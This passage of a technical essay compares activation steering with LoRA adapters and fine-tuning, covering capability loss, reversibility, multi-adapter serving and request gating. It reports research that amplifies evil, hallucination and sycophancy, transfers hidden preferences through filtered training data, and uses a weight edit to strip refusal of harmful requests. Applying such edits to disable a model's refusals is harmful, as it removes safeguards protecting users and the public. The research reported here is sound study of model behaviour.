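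Vectors did worse when the model had to learn something new. The researchers invented six people, made ten pictures of each, and used supervised fine-tuning to teach an image model their faces. They then fitted a set of vectors to the fine-tuned model, and also a LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters. The vectors recovered 68 to 83 percent of the gain in facial similarity, while the adapter recovered 81 to 91 percent. In the published examples, the vectors produced the person's rough appearance but a different face. After reinforcement learning, by contrast, an adapter of this size had no detectable advantage over vectors on the image models.

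This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do. A vector can make a model that already renders letters do so more reliably, but it is harder to store the details of a face new to the model in a vector. The comparison changed both the training method and the task, so it doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning always needs an input-dependent update. Supervised training on a tone of voice, for example, might need only a constant shift.

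### Writing a vector into the weights

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, went in the other direction, from vectors to weights, and also measured unrelated capabilities. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original weights. Perin and colleagues built a similar difference from a steering vector, without fine-tuning.

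They begin by writing a weight matrix W as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where each vᵢ is an input direction, uᵢ is the matching output direction, and σᵢ is how strongly W responds to that input. With s as the steering vector scaled to length 1, their update is

ΔW = α s qᵀ, where q = Σ ±σᵢvᵢ

They choose each sign so that its term pushes toward the behavior for an average input μ. For any other input x, the update adds α(q·x)s.

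For example, let W respond with strength 2 to the first coordinate and 1 to the second, and let μ = (1, −1). Then q = (2, −1), and the average input gets a push of 3α. The input (1, 1) gets a push of α, and (1, 3) gets −α, which points away from the behavior. Because the push varies with the input, the update resembles a rank-1 adapter whose weights come from a formula, and does not exactly reproduce a steering vector.

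Perin and colleagues tested the edit on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for evil, hallucination and sycophancy. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100. They compared the edit with run-time steering and two methods based on fine-tuning. The first was an ordinary task vector, which they trained with LoRA while also training the embeddings and output layer. The second, contrastive weight steering, takes the weight change learned from examples with the trait, subtracts the change learned from examples without it, and scales the result.

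For each method, they chose the setting with the highest trait score that kept coherence at 70 or above. This doesn't equalize strength. On Llama's evil trait, for example, steering scored 14 and the edit 63. A few results have similar trait scores, and the table below shows two such groups for sycophancy in Qwen. MMLU and GSM8K scores are percentages. In the suppression test, prompts told the model to be sycophantic.

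| Setting | Method | Sycophancy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | Unmodified | 4.4 | 71.8 | 78.5 |
| | Run-time steering | 90.5 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| | Training-free edit | 89.8 | 71.8 | 77.5 |
| | Contrastive weight steering | 91.0 | 71.7 | 63.8 |
| Suppressed | Unmodified | 64.7 | 71.8 | 78.5 |
| | Run-time steering | 10.9 | 71.5 | 75.6 |
| | Fine-tuned task vector | 10.5 | 71.7 | 79.8 |

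At nearly equal amplification, steering lost 2.8 points on GSM8K and the training-free edit lost 1.1. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the difference between these two losses could be due to chance. The 14.7-point loss from contrastive weight steering is too large to be due to chance.

In the suppression test, the fine-tuned task vector scored 4.2 points higher on GSM8K than steering, or about 2.6 standard errors of the difference. On hallucination in the same model, it also suppressed the trait more than steering (33.7 against 38.6) and lost less on GSM8K. These results favor a weight update over a fixed vector at similar strength, but they cover only two traits in one model. A method tuned for amplification may also perform below its best when reversed.

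Weight updates also differed greatly in how much they reduced capability, from very little to almost completely, even at similar behavioral strength. When Perin and colleagues amplified hallucination in Llama, the training-free edit and contrastive weight steering reached almost the same trait score (98.6 and 99.1), but GSM8K accuracy was 73.4 percent with the first and 36.1 percent with the second. When they reversed both updates to suppress the trait, accuracy was 78.5 and 0.3 percent, respectively. Contrastive weight steering multiplied the trained difference by six, which may have pushed it far beyond the range where it works well.

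Testing only on MMLU would have missed much of this damage. The model that scored 0.3 percent on GSM8K scored 64.2 percent on MMLU, only 4 points below normal. Similarly, when the training-free edit was used to amplify hallucination in Llama, MMLU fell by only 0.2 points, but coherence fell from 90.5 to 73.9 out of 100.

### Why the edit did better than steering

The edit changed 6 to 17 layers in the main experiments, while steering used one. To remove this difference, Perin and colleagues applied both methods to layer 16 of Llama, tested both at the same coefficients, and plotted the trait against MMLU. The edit still had the better trade-off, whether they added the steering vector after attention or after the whole block.

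They suggest that the advantage comes from encoding the intervention in the weights, but it more likely comes from the edit pushing harder on some inputs than on others. Encoding in the weights can't be the full explanation, because a program could compute α(q·x)s while the model runs, add it to the attention output, and produce exactly the same text. A fair test of whether the input-dependent size matters would add the same direction at run time, once with a constant size and once with the input-dependent size.

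The gap widened when Perin and colleagues suppressed all three traits at once. With Llama, adding the three steering vectors together lowered GSM8K accuracy from 77.1 to 55.0 percent, while adding the three edits together gave 79.2 percent. The edits also suppressed every trait more strongly, so steering's lower accuracy can't be explained by stronger suppression. With Qwen, accuracy was 6.2 percent with steering and 69.6 percent with the edits. Applying all three vectors at a single layer may have caused some of the damage from steering.

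### Training a model to imitate steering

Fine-tuning on text from a steered model can also move a vector into the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studied this using a "teacher" model told to love cats. The teacher writes lists of numbers, and the researchers remove anything that refers to cats. A "student" copy of the same model, fine-tuned on those numbers, then starts to prefer cats too.

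Blank and colleagues measured how the instruction shifted the teacher's activations on average, and how training shifted the student's. The student's shift aligned increasingly with the teacher's over training. Adding the student's shift to the original model made it express the preference without any fine-tuning. When they restored the original activations along that direction in the student, more than half of the trained behavior disappeared, so the direction was important but may not have accounted for everything the student learned.

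The vector's effect during steering also predicted what training would transfer. Across 16 animals, the correlation (rank or linear) between steering effect and transfer was 0.75, and none of the four animals whose vectors had no effect transferred.

Steering the teacher with a vector instead of an instruction gave the same kind of result. The student learned the direction even when the vector was random, but the transfer was weaker and less consistent under full fine-tuning than under LoRA. The number-list version worked only with low-rank training. LoRA may therefore be more likely than full fine-tuning to store a behavior as something close to a steering vector, so we can't infer what full fine-tuning would have learned from a vector extracted from LoRA. These experiments measured the transferred behavior and the direction behind it, but not losses in unrelated capability.

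An informal 2024 experiment, called representation tuning, trained the direction into the weights more directly. The experimenter found an honesty vector in Llama 2 13B Chat, then adjusted some attention weights until the model's activations lined up with it. On morally ambiguous questions, this changed the answers more than run-time steering or ordinary fine-tuning on labeled answers. Perplexity on Wikipedia text generally rose by less than 1 percent. The methods weren't compared at equal behavioral strength, though, and low perplexity doesn't rule out worse reasoning. Both steering and representation tuning also made some models label every statement true or every statement false, which suggests that the vector was imprecise.

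### The same vector during training or afterward

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used the vector for an unwanted trait in two ways to stop fine-tuning from giving a model that trait. The first was to fine-tune the model as usual and subtract the vector whenever the model ran. The second was to add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterward. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less toward it.

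Both approaches reduced the trait, but Chen and colleagues found that MMLU scores tended to fall as they subtracted more of the vector at run time, while steering during training preserved the scores better. Perin and colleagues later used the run-time method without this extra fine-tuning, and MMLU scores stayed within 1.1 points of normal in all their single-trait tests. Run-time steering therefore doesn't always visibly lower MMLU scores, and its effect depends on both the steering strength and the model.

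Chen and colleagues' experiment compares applying a vector during training with applying it afterward, more than it compares ways to store a behavior. A model trained with the vector learns less of the trait and then runs without the vector. A model trained without it learns the trait and later needs the vector to counter it. Avoiding these two opposing changes may preserve more capability, but that doesn't mean writing the same final behavior into the weights would always do so.

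### When the two forms should cost the same

An adapter that adds exactly the same vector to every token is equivalent to a steering vector, so the two must reduce capability by the same amount. The extraction experiments suggest that some trained behaviors are close to this case, and the diffusion results suggest that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning is too. For these behaviors, a large difference in capability loss probably comes from the choice of vector, layer, strength or training recipe, not from whether the change is in the weights.

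A fixed vector can lose more capability than an adapter when inputs need shifts in the same direction but of different sizes. Suppose half of all requests need a shift of 1 to show the behavior and the other half need a shift of 3. An adapter can give each half the shift it needs, but a fixed vector has to add 3 everywhere to work on both. If the loss is the square of the shift, the adapter loses 5 units on average, (1 + 9)/2, and the vector loses 9. If some inputs need a shift of +1 and others need −1, making the vector longer doesn't help, because it moves one group the wrong way. Later layers can sometimes turn the same vector into different effects, as attention did in the image models, but the vector itself has the same size and direction for every input.

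An experimenter could tell which case applies by recording the adapter's shifts on prompts that call for the behavior and on ordinary benchmark questions. If the shifts have similar directions and lengths on both sets, a fixed vector should reduce capability by nearly the same amount as the adapter. If they are much shorter on the benchmark questions, the adapter is selective in a way that a fixed vector would not be. Wang and colleagues took a first step toward this test with their passage about Trafalgar, but their cosine similarities compare only the directions of the shifts.

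## How far each method can be undone or limited to single requests

Even if a steering vector and an adapter reduce capability equally, an operator may prefer the one that is easier to remove or to turn off for most users. "Reversible" can mean three things: the operator can restore the original model exactly, switch the change on for one request and off for the next, or adjust its strength without more training.

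| Method | Exact restoration | Switching per request | Changing strength without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Yes, by removing the hook | Yes, if the serving software supports it | Yes, through the coefficient |
| Detached LoRA adapter | Yes, by unloading it | Yes | Yes, by multiplying BA by a number |
| Merged LoRA adapter | Yes, from a saved copy of the original weights; subtracting the adapter is approximate | Only with a second copy of the model | Yes, if the operator still has the adapter |
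| Full fine-tuning | Yes, from a saved copy or an exact record of the difference | Only with a second copy of the model | Yes, if the operator still has the original weights |

Activation steering and unmerged LoRA adapters can be undone or limited to single requests to nearly the same extent. The larger difference is between changes that stay separate from the base weights and changes written into them.

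### Restoring the original model

Steering software usually uses a hook, a small function that adds the scaled steering vector αv to a chosen layer's output each time the layer runs. Deleting the hook restores the model's original behavior because the weights never changed. Unloading a LoRA adapter that hasn't been merged into the weights does the same, since the layer goes back from computing (W + BA)x to computing Wx. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, can load and unload adapters while it runs, but its *LoRA Adapters* documentation page warns against allowing this in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment.

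Removing a steering vector or LoRA adapter in the middle of a conversation doesn't immediately end its effect. The KV cache stores the attention keys and values of already processed tokens for reuse. Some of them still carry that effect, so the software has to recompute them. The model's earlier replies also stay in the conversation and can influence later ones.

Merging replaces W with W + BA. Subtracting BA restores W in exact arithmetic, but computers round each weight to a limited number of digits, so the restored weights can differ slightly from the originals. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding an update of 0.00123 to a weight of 0.512 gives 0.51323, which is stored as 0.513. Subtracting the update gives 0.51177, which rounds back to the original 0.512. But adding an update of 0.0456 to a weight of 0.00123 gives 0.04683, which is stored as 0.0468. Subtracting the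 update then gives 0.00120 instead of 0.00123. The error mostly affects weights that are small compared with their update.

Real models have a similar problem. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. Hu and colleagues suggested switching a model between tasks by subtracting one adapter and adding another, but each new adapter can introduce its own rounding error. Keeping an untouched copy of the affected matrices and always merging into that copy avoids the problem.

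Restoring a fully fine-tuned model is simple if the operator kept the original checkpoint. For a model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each, the checkpoint takes up about 14 GB, and it can restore any number of versions fine-tuned from it. The operator could instead store the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights, but if that difference is rounded to 16 bits, subtracting it may not recover every weight exactly, as with a merged adapter. A record of which bits changed would restore every weight.

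Full fine-tuning is permanent only for someone who lacks the original weights, such as a user who downloads a fine-tuned model whose developer never released the original. Merging a LoRA adapter becomes harder to undo if someone trains the merged model further. Subtracting the adapter then leaves the original weights plus the later update, a combination nobody has trained or tested.

### Reversibility as a rating

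Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that steering is a form of model adaptation and should be judged by the same criteria as fine-tuning. They use earlier studies to rate each method on eight criteria. A plus means studies commonly demonstrate the property, a minus means they systematically report a limitation or drawback, and a zero means the evidence is mixed, scarce or highly dependent on the task. The table leaves out their ratings for prompting and some other methods. "Dictionary steering" means steering with sparse-autoencoder features.

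| Criterion | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Mean-difference steering | Trained steering | Dictionary steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalization | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity (few side effects) | − | 0 | + | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | − | + | + | 0 | − |
| Data efficiency | − | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| Composability | − | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
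| Reversibility | − | + | + | + | + |

In the table, LoRA and all three kinds of steering get a plus for reversibility, so even by these ratings, reversibility is no reason to prefer steering to LoRA. The plus for LoRA fits an adapter kept separate from the model's weights, but the table has no separate entry for an adapter merged into them.

Ostermann and colleagues define reversibility broadly enough to include undoing a change, switching it per request and adjusting its strength. Anyone who has the base model can undo full fine-tuning by loading it, yet full fine-tuning gets a minus on the grounds that it changes the weights permanently and that reverting "requires retraining from the base model". The minus makes more sense for switching per request and adjusting strength, which are both awkward with a fully fine-tuned model. Ostermann and colleagues also note that researchers rarely evaluate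 reversibility directly because the answer often seems trivial.

The specificity ratings are the most relevant to capability cost, but they don't come from matched comparisons. The plus rating for mean-difference steering is based partly on a reported MMLU loss of 2 to 4 percent, and MMLU can miss damage that shows up in written-out reasoning. Ostermann and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative rather than definitive.

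### When the behavior returns but the weights don't

An operator without the original weights might try to undo a change by training the model until it behaves normally. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that this can restore normal behavior while leaving the change in place. They wrote steering into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data.

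Their form of steering doesn't add a fixed vector. It weakens or strengthens whatever part of an activation already lies along a direction d, where d has length 1. To weaken it, they replace each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W′ = W − a d dᵀW

With a = 1, the edit completely removes the output's component along d. If d = (1, 0), an output of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens that component instead. They used subtraction to stop models from refusing harmful requests and addition to shorten answers.

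The table gives averages over the five models. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, here rewards answers that a separate model scores highly.

| Measure | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers (tokens) | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning brought back much of the refusal, even though the researchers estimate that only about 0.1 percent of its examples were refusals. RLHF hardly affected either edit. The two training runs used different datasets and settings, so this doesn't show that RLHF generally preserves edits better. Glass and colleagues think the difference depends on how strongly the training opposes the edited behavior.

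To find out whether fine-tuning had reversed the edit, they compared the edit E with the later update U, treating each as one long list of numbers:

fraction reversed = −(U·E) / (E·E)

Suppose the edit is E = (−1, 0) and the update is U = (0.005, 0.5). The update is half as long as the edit but cancels only 0.5 percent of it, because almost all of the update is perpendicular to the edit. Across all 20 combinations of model, edit and training, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79 percent of the edit, and 0.09 percent on average.

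The brevity edit in the model SOLAR-10.7B is a harmless example. It cut the average answer from 127 to 72 tokens. Supervised fine-tuning brought the average back to 128 but left the edit almost entirely intact. The model would have seemed back to normal if judged by answer length alone.

Glass and colleagues conclude that training worked around the edit, but they didn't identify how. They measured reversal only in the attention-output and MLP-output matrices, so the compensating changes could be elsewhere, and they didn't test later training with LoRA. Still, their result shows that recovered behavior doesn't prove the original weights were restored. Comparing the weight files or their cryptographic checksums would test that directly.

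An edit that is still in the weights may no longer have its intended effect. Glass and colleagues recommend retesting the behavior after any further training. They prefer steering at run time where the software allows hooks, because an operator can compute a new vector from the newly trained model.

### Serving many adapters from one model

To limit an adapter to certain requests, a server has to run requests with and without it at the same time. The simplest way is to merge each adapter into its own copy of the model, but this wastes memory and processing time. A graphics processor (GPU) generates text for many requests almost as quickly as for one, and splitting the requests among separate models loses most of that saving. In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) report that one generation step took 11 milliseconds for a single short request and 13 milliseconds for 32.

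*Punica* keeps one copy of the base model. At each layer, it computes Wx for all requests together, then adds each request's own BAx. It loads an adapter from main memory in about 2 milliseconds and adds about 2 milliseconds to each generated token. When every request used the same adapter, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 1,044 tokens per second. vLLM produced 1,140 without an adapter, so the adapter and other differences between the two systems reduced speed by about 8 percent. *Punica* was about equally fast when every request used a different adapter. The 12 times higher throughput it reports is relative to systems that couldn't batch different adapters.

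*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) extends this by keeping thousands of adapters in main memory and copying only those in use to the GPU. The table shows requests completed per second for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with rank-8 adapters on an 80 GB GPU.

| Number of adapters | Shared base model | Separate merged copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory |
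| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory |

Going from 5 to 2,000 adapters slowed the shared system by only 5.5 percent. Memory explains why separate copies fail. Five copies of a 14 GB model take up 70 GB before the server has stored anything about its requests. A rank-8 adapter on the four attention matrices of each layer takes about 17 MB, so 2,000 of them take about 34 GB of main memory. (A single steering vector for this model takes 8 KB.)

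Merging is still faster when every request needs the same adapter. Sheng and colleagues also tested a server that merged one adapter at a time into a single model and switched between adapters. It was faster than their system with one adapter but slower with more than two, because switching left the GPU idle. They compared speed but did not check whether repeated switching had altered the base weights.

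These abilities are now available outside research systems. In vLLM, a request names an adapter as if it were a separate model, and the server can process that request alongside requests for the base model. SGLang, another serving program, allows up to eight adapters in a batch by default, according to its *LoRA Serving* page.

A fully fine-tuned model can't share the base model's weights in this way, because every weight may differ. The operator can still route some requests to a separate fine-tuned copy. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that copy takes another 14 GB of GPU memory, and if only a few requests need it, it will mostly run small, inefficient batches.

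### Steering one request in a shared batch

Steering files are smaller than adapter files, but standard serving software has supported adapters better. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) explains that serving engines reduce costs by disabling some of the access to a model's internals that developers have during research. Operators who want to steer therefore need a plug-in or a modified engine.

The plug-in also has to track which tokens belong to which request. vLLM combines tokens from many requests into one pass through the model, so a hook that adds αv to every token would steer every user's output. The *vLLM-Lens* plug-in reads where each request starts and ends in the batch, then adds the vector only to the request that specifies it. An engine that reuses cached text between requests must also keep steered and unsteered caches separate, or the steering can affect another user's answer.

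*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured how much steering slows vLLM. They steered a 1.5-billion-parameter model with vectors of zeros so that steering wouldn't change the length of the answers. The table shows how much throughput fell when the server handled many requests together.

| Steering | Answers up to 128 tokens | Answers up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10.3% | 4.2% |
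| All 28 layers | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors at all layers | 18.9% | 9.4% |

Steering 28 layers was only slightly slower than steering one, so most of the delay probably comes from the software around the addition rather than the addition itself. Adding a few thousand numbers takes very little time compared with multiplying by the model's weight matrices. The percentage slowdown may be smaller in larger models, which spend longer on each layer.

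Other measurements show less delay from steering. In the *vLLM Hook* slides, a demonstration on Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model took about 2.7 seconds in vLLM both with and without steering, a difference of 0.04 seconds. The same task took 25.1 seconds with steering in the Hugging Face library, which researchers commonly use. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports that contrastive vectors added 0 to 3 percent to the runtime of diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly refining a whole text. Sparse-autoencoder steering added 5 to 51 percent because it runs a second network at each step. These figures cannot be compared directly with those for *Punica* or *S-LoRA* because the models and hardware differ, but a fixed vector has no obvious speed advantage over an efficiently served adapter.

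Strength is easier to vary with steering because each request can carry its own coefficient. A vLLM request identifies a LoRA adapter by name, ID and path, but has no setting for strength. The operator can save a second version of the adapter under another name, with its B matrix multiplied by 0.5. If the adapter has been merged, they would have to add or subtract a multiple of BA and rewrite the model's weights. They can also scale a full fine-tuning update, but each new strength needs another full model.

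### Average loss over a service's traffic

Suppose 5 percent of a service's requests need a behavior, and the intervention that produces it lowers accuracy by 4 points whenever it is active. If the operator switches the intervention on only for those requests, the average loss over all traffic is 0.05 × 4, or 0.2 points. If they merge it into the only copy of the model, the average loss is 4 points.

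The calculation is the same for vectors and adapters. A vector that lowered capability by 8 points would lose only 0.4 points on average if it were applied to 5% of requests, which is less than a merged adapter that lowered capability by 1 point on every request. If the same adapter were kept unmerged and applied to only 5% of requests, it would lose 0.05 points on average. Comparing switched steering with a merged adapter therefore mixes the effect of the method with the effect of how the operator deployed it.

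The average doesn't show that requests needing the behavior still lose the full 4 points. Their actual loss could be larger or smaller, because the benchmark figure comes from unrelated tasks. A selective adapter would narrow the gap between merging and switching. If it lowered scores by 4 points on requests that needed the behavior and by 0.5 on the rest, merging it would lower the average by 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.68 points.

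### When the gate makes mistakes

Something has to decide which requests get the intervention. The calling application may know, for example because it offers a separate mode for children. Otherwise the service needs a gate, a rule or classifier that decides from the request itself. Let p be the share of requests that need the behavior, h the share of those that the gate catches, and f the share of all other requests for which it switches the intervention on by mistake. If the intervention costs c points whenever it is active, the average loss is

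c[ph + (1 − p)f]

The table uses p = 5 percent and c = 4 points, with invented gates.

| Gate | h | f | Average loss | Requests wrongly left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.20 points | 0 |
| Few false alarms | 90% | 1% | 0.22 points | 5 in 1,000 |
| More false alarms | 90% | 5% | 0.37 points | 5 in 1,000 |
| Very cautious | 99% | 20% | 0.96 points | 0.5 in 1,000 |
| Always on | 100% | 100% | 4.00 points | 0 |

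When few requests need the behavior, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that many of the affected requests didn't need the intervention. With the third gate, a 5 percent rate puts that share at slightly more than half. A gate that misses many requests can also have a low average loss, so a fair comparison has to report both misses and false alarms. If the behavior is refusing dangerous requests, the operator may well accept the very cautious gate, particularly since people will try to word such requests so that the gate misses them.

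Even simple rules for choosing an adapter can fail. vLLM can automatically apply an adapter when a prompt contains audio or another registered type of input, but it allows only one adapter per prompt. If a prompt contains two types that each have a registered adapter, vLLM applies neither.

Some forms of steering have a small practical advantage over adapters when a gate uses the model's own activations to switch the intervention on. The gate can't work until the model has processed at least part of the prompt. Contrastive Activation Addition steers only the tokens after the prompt, so it can start at that point and keep the existing cache. An adapter normally acts on the prompt as well, so the server would have to process the prompt again with the adapter on, or continue from a cache computed without it.
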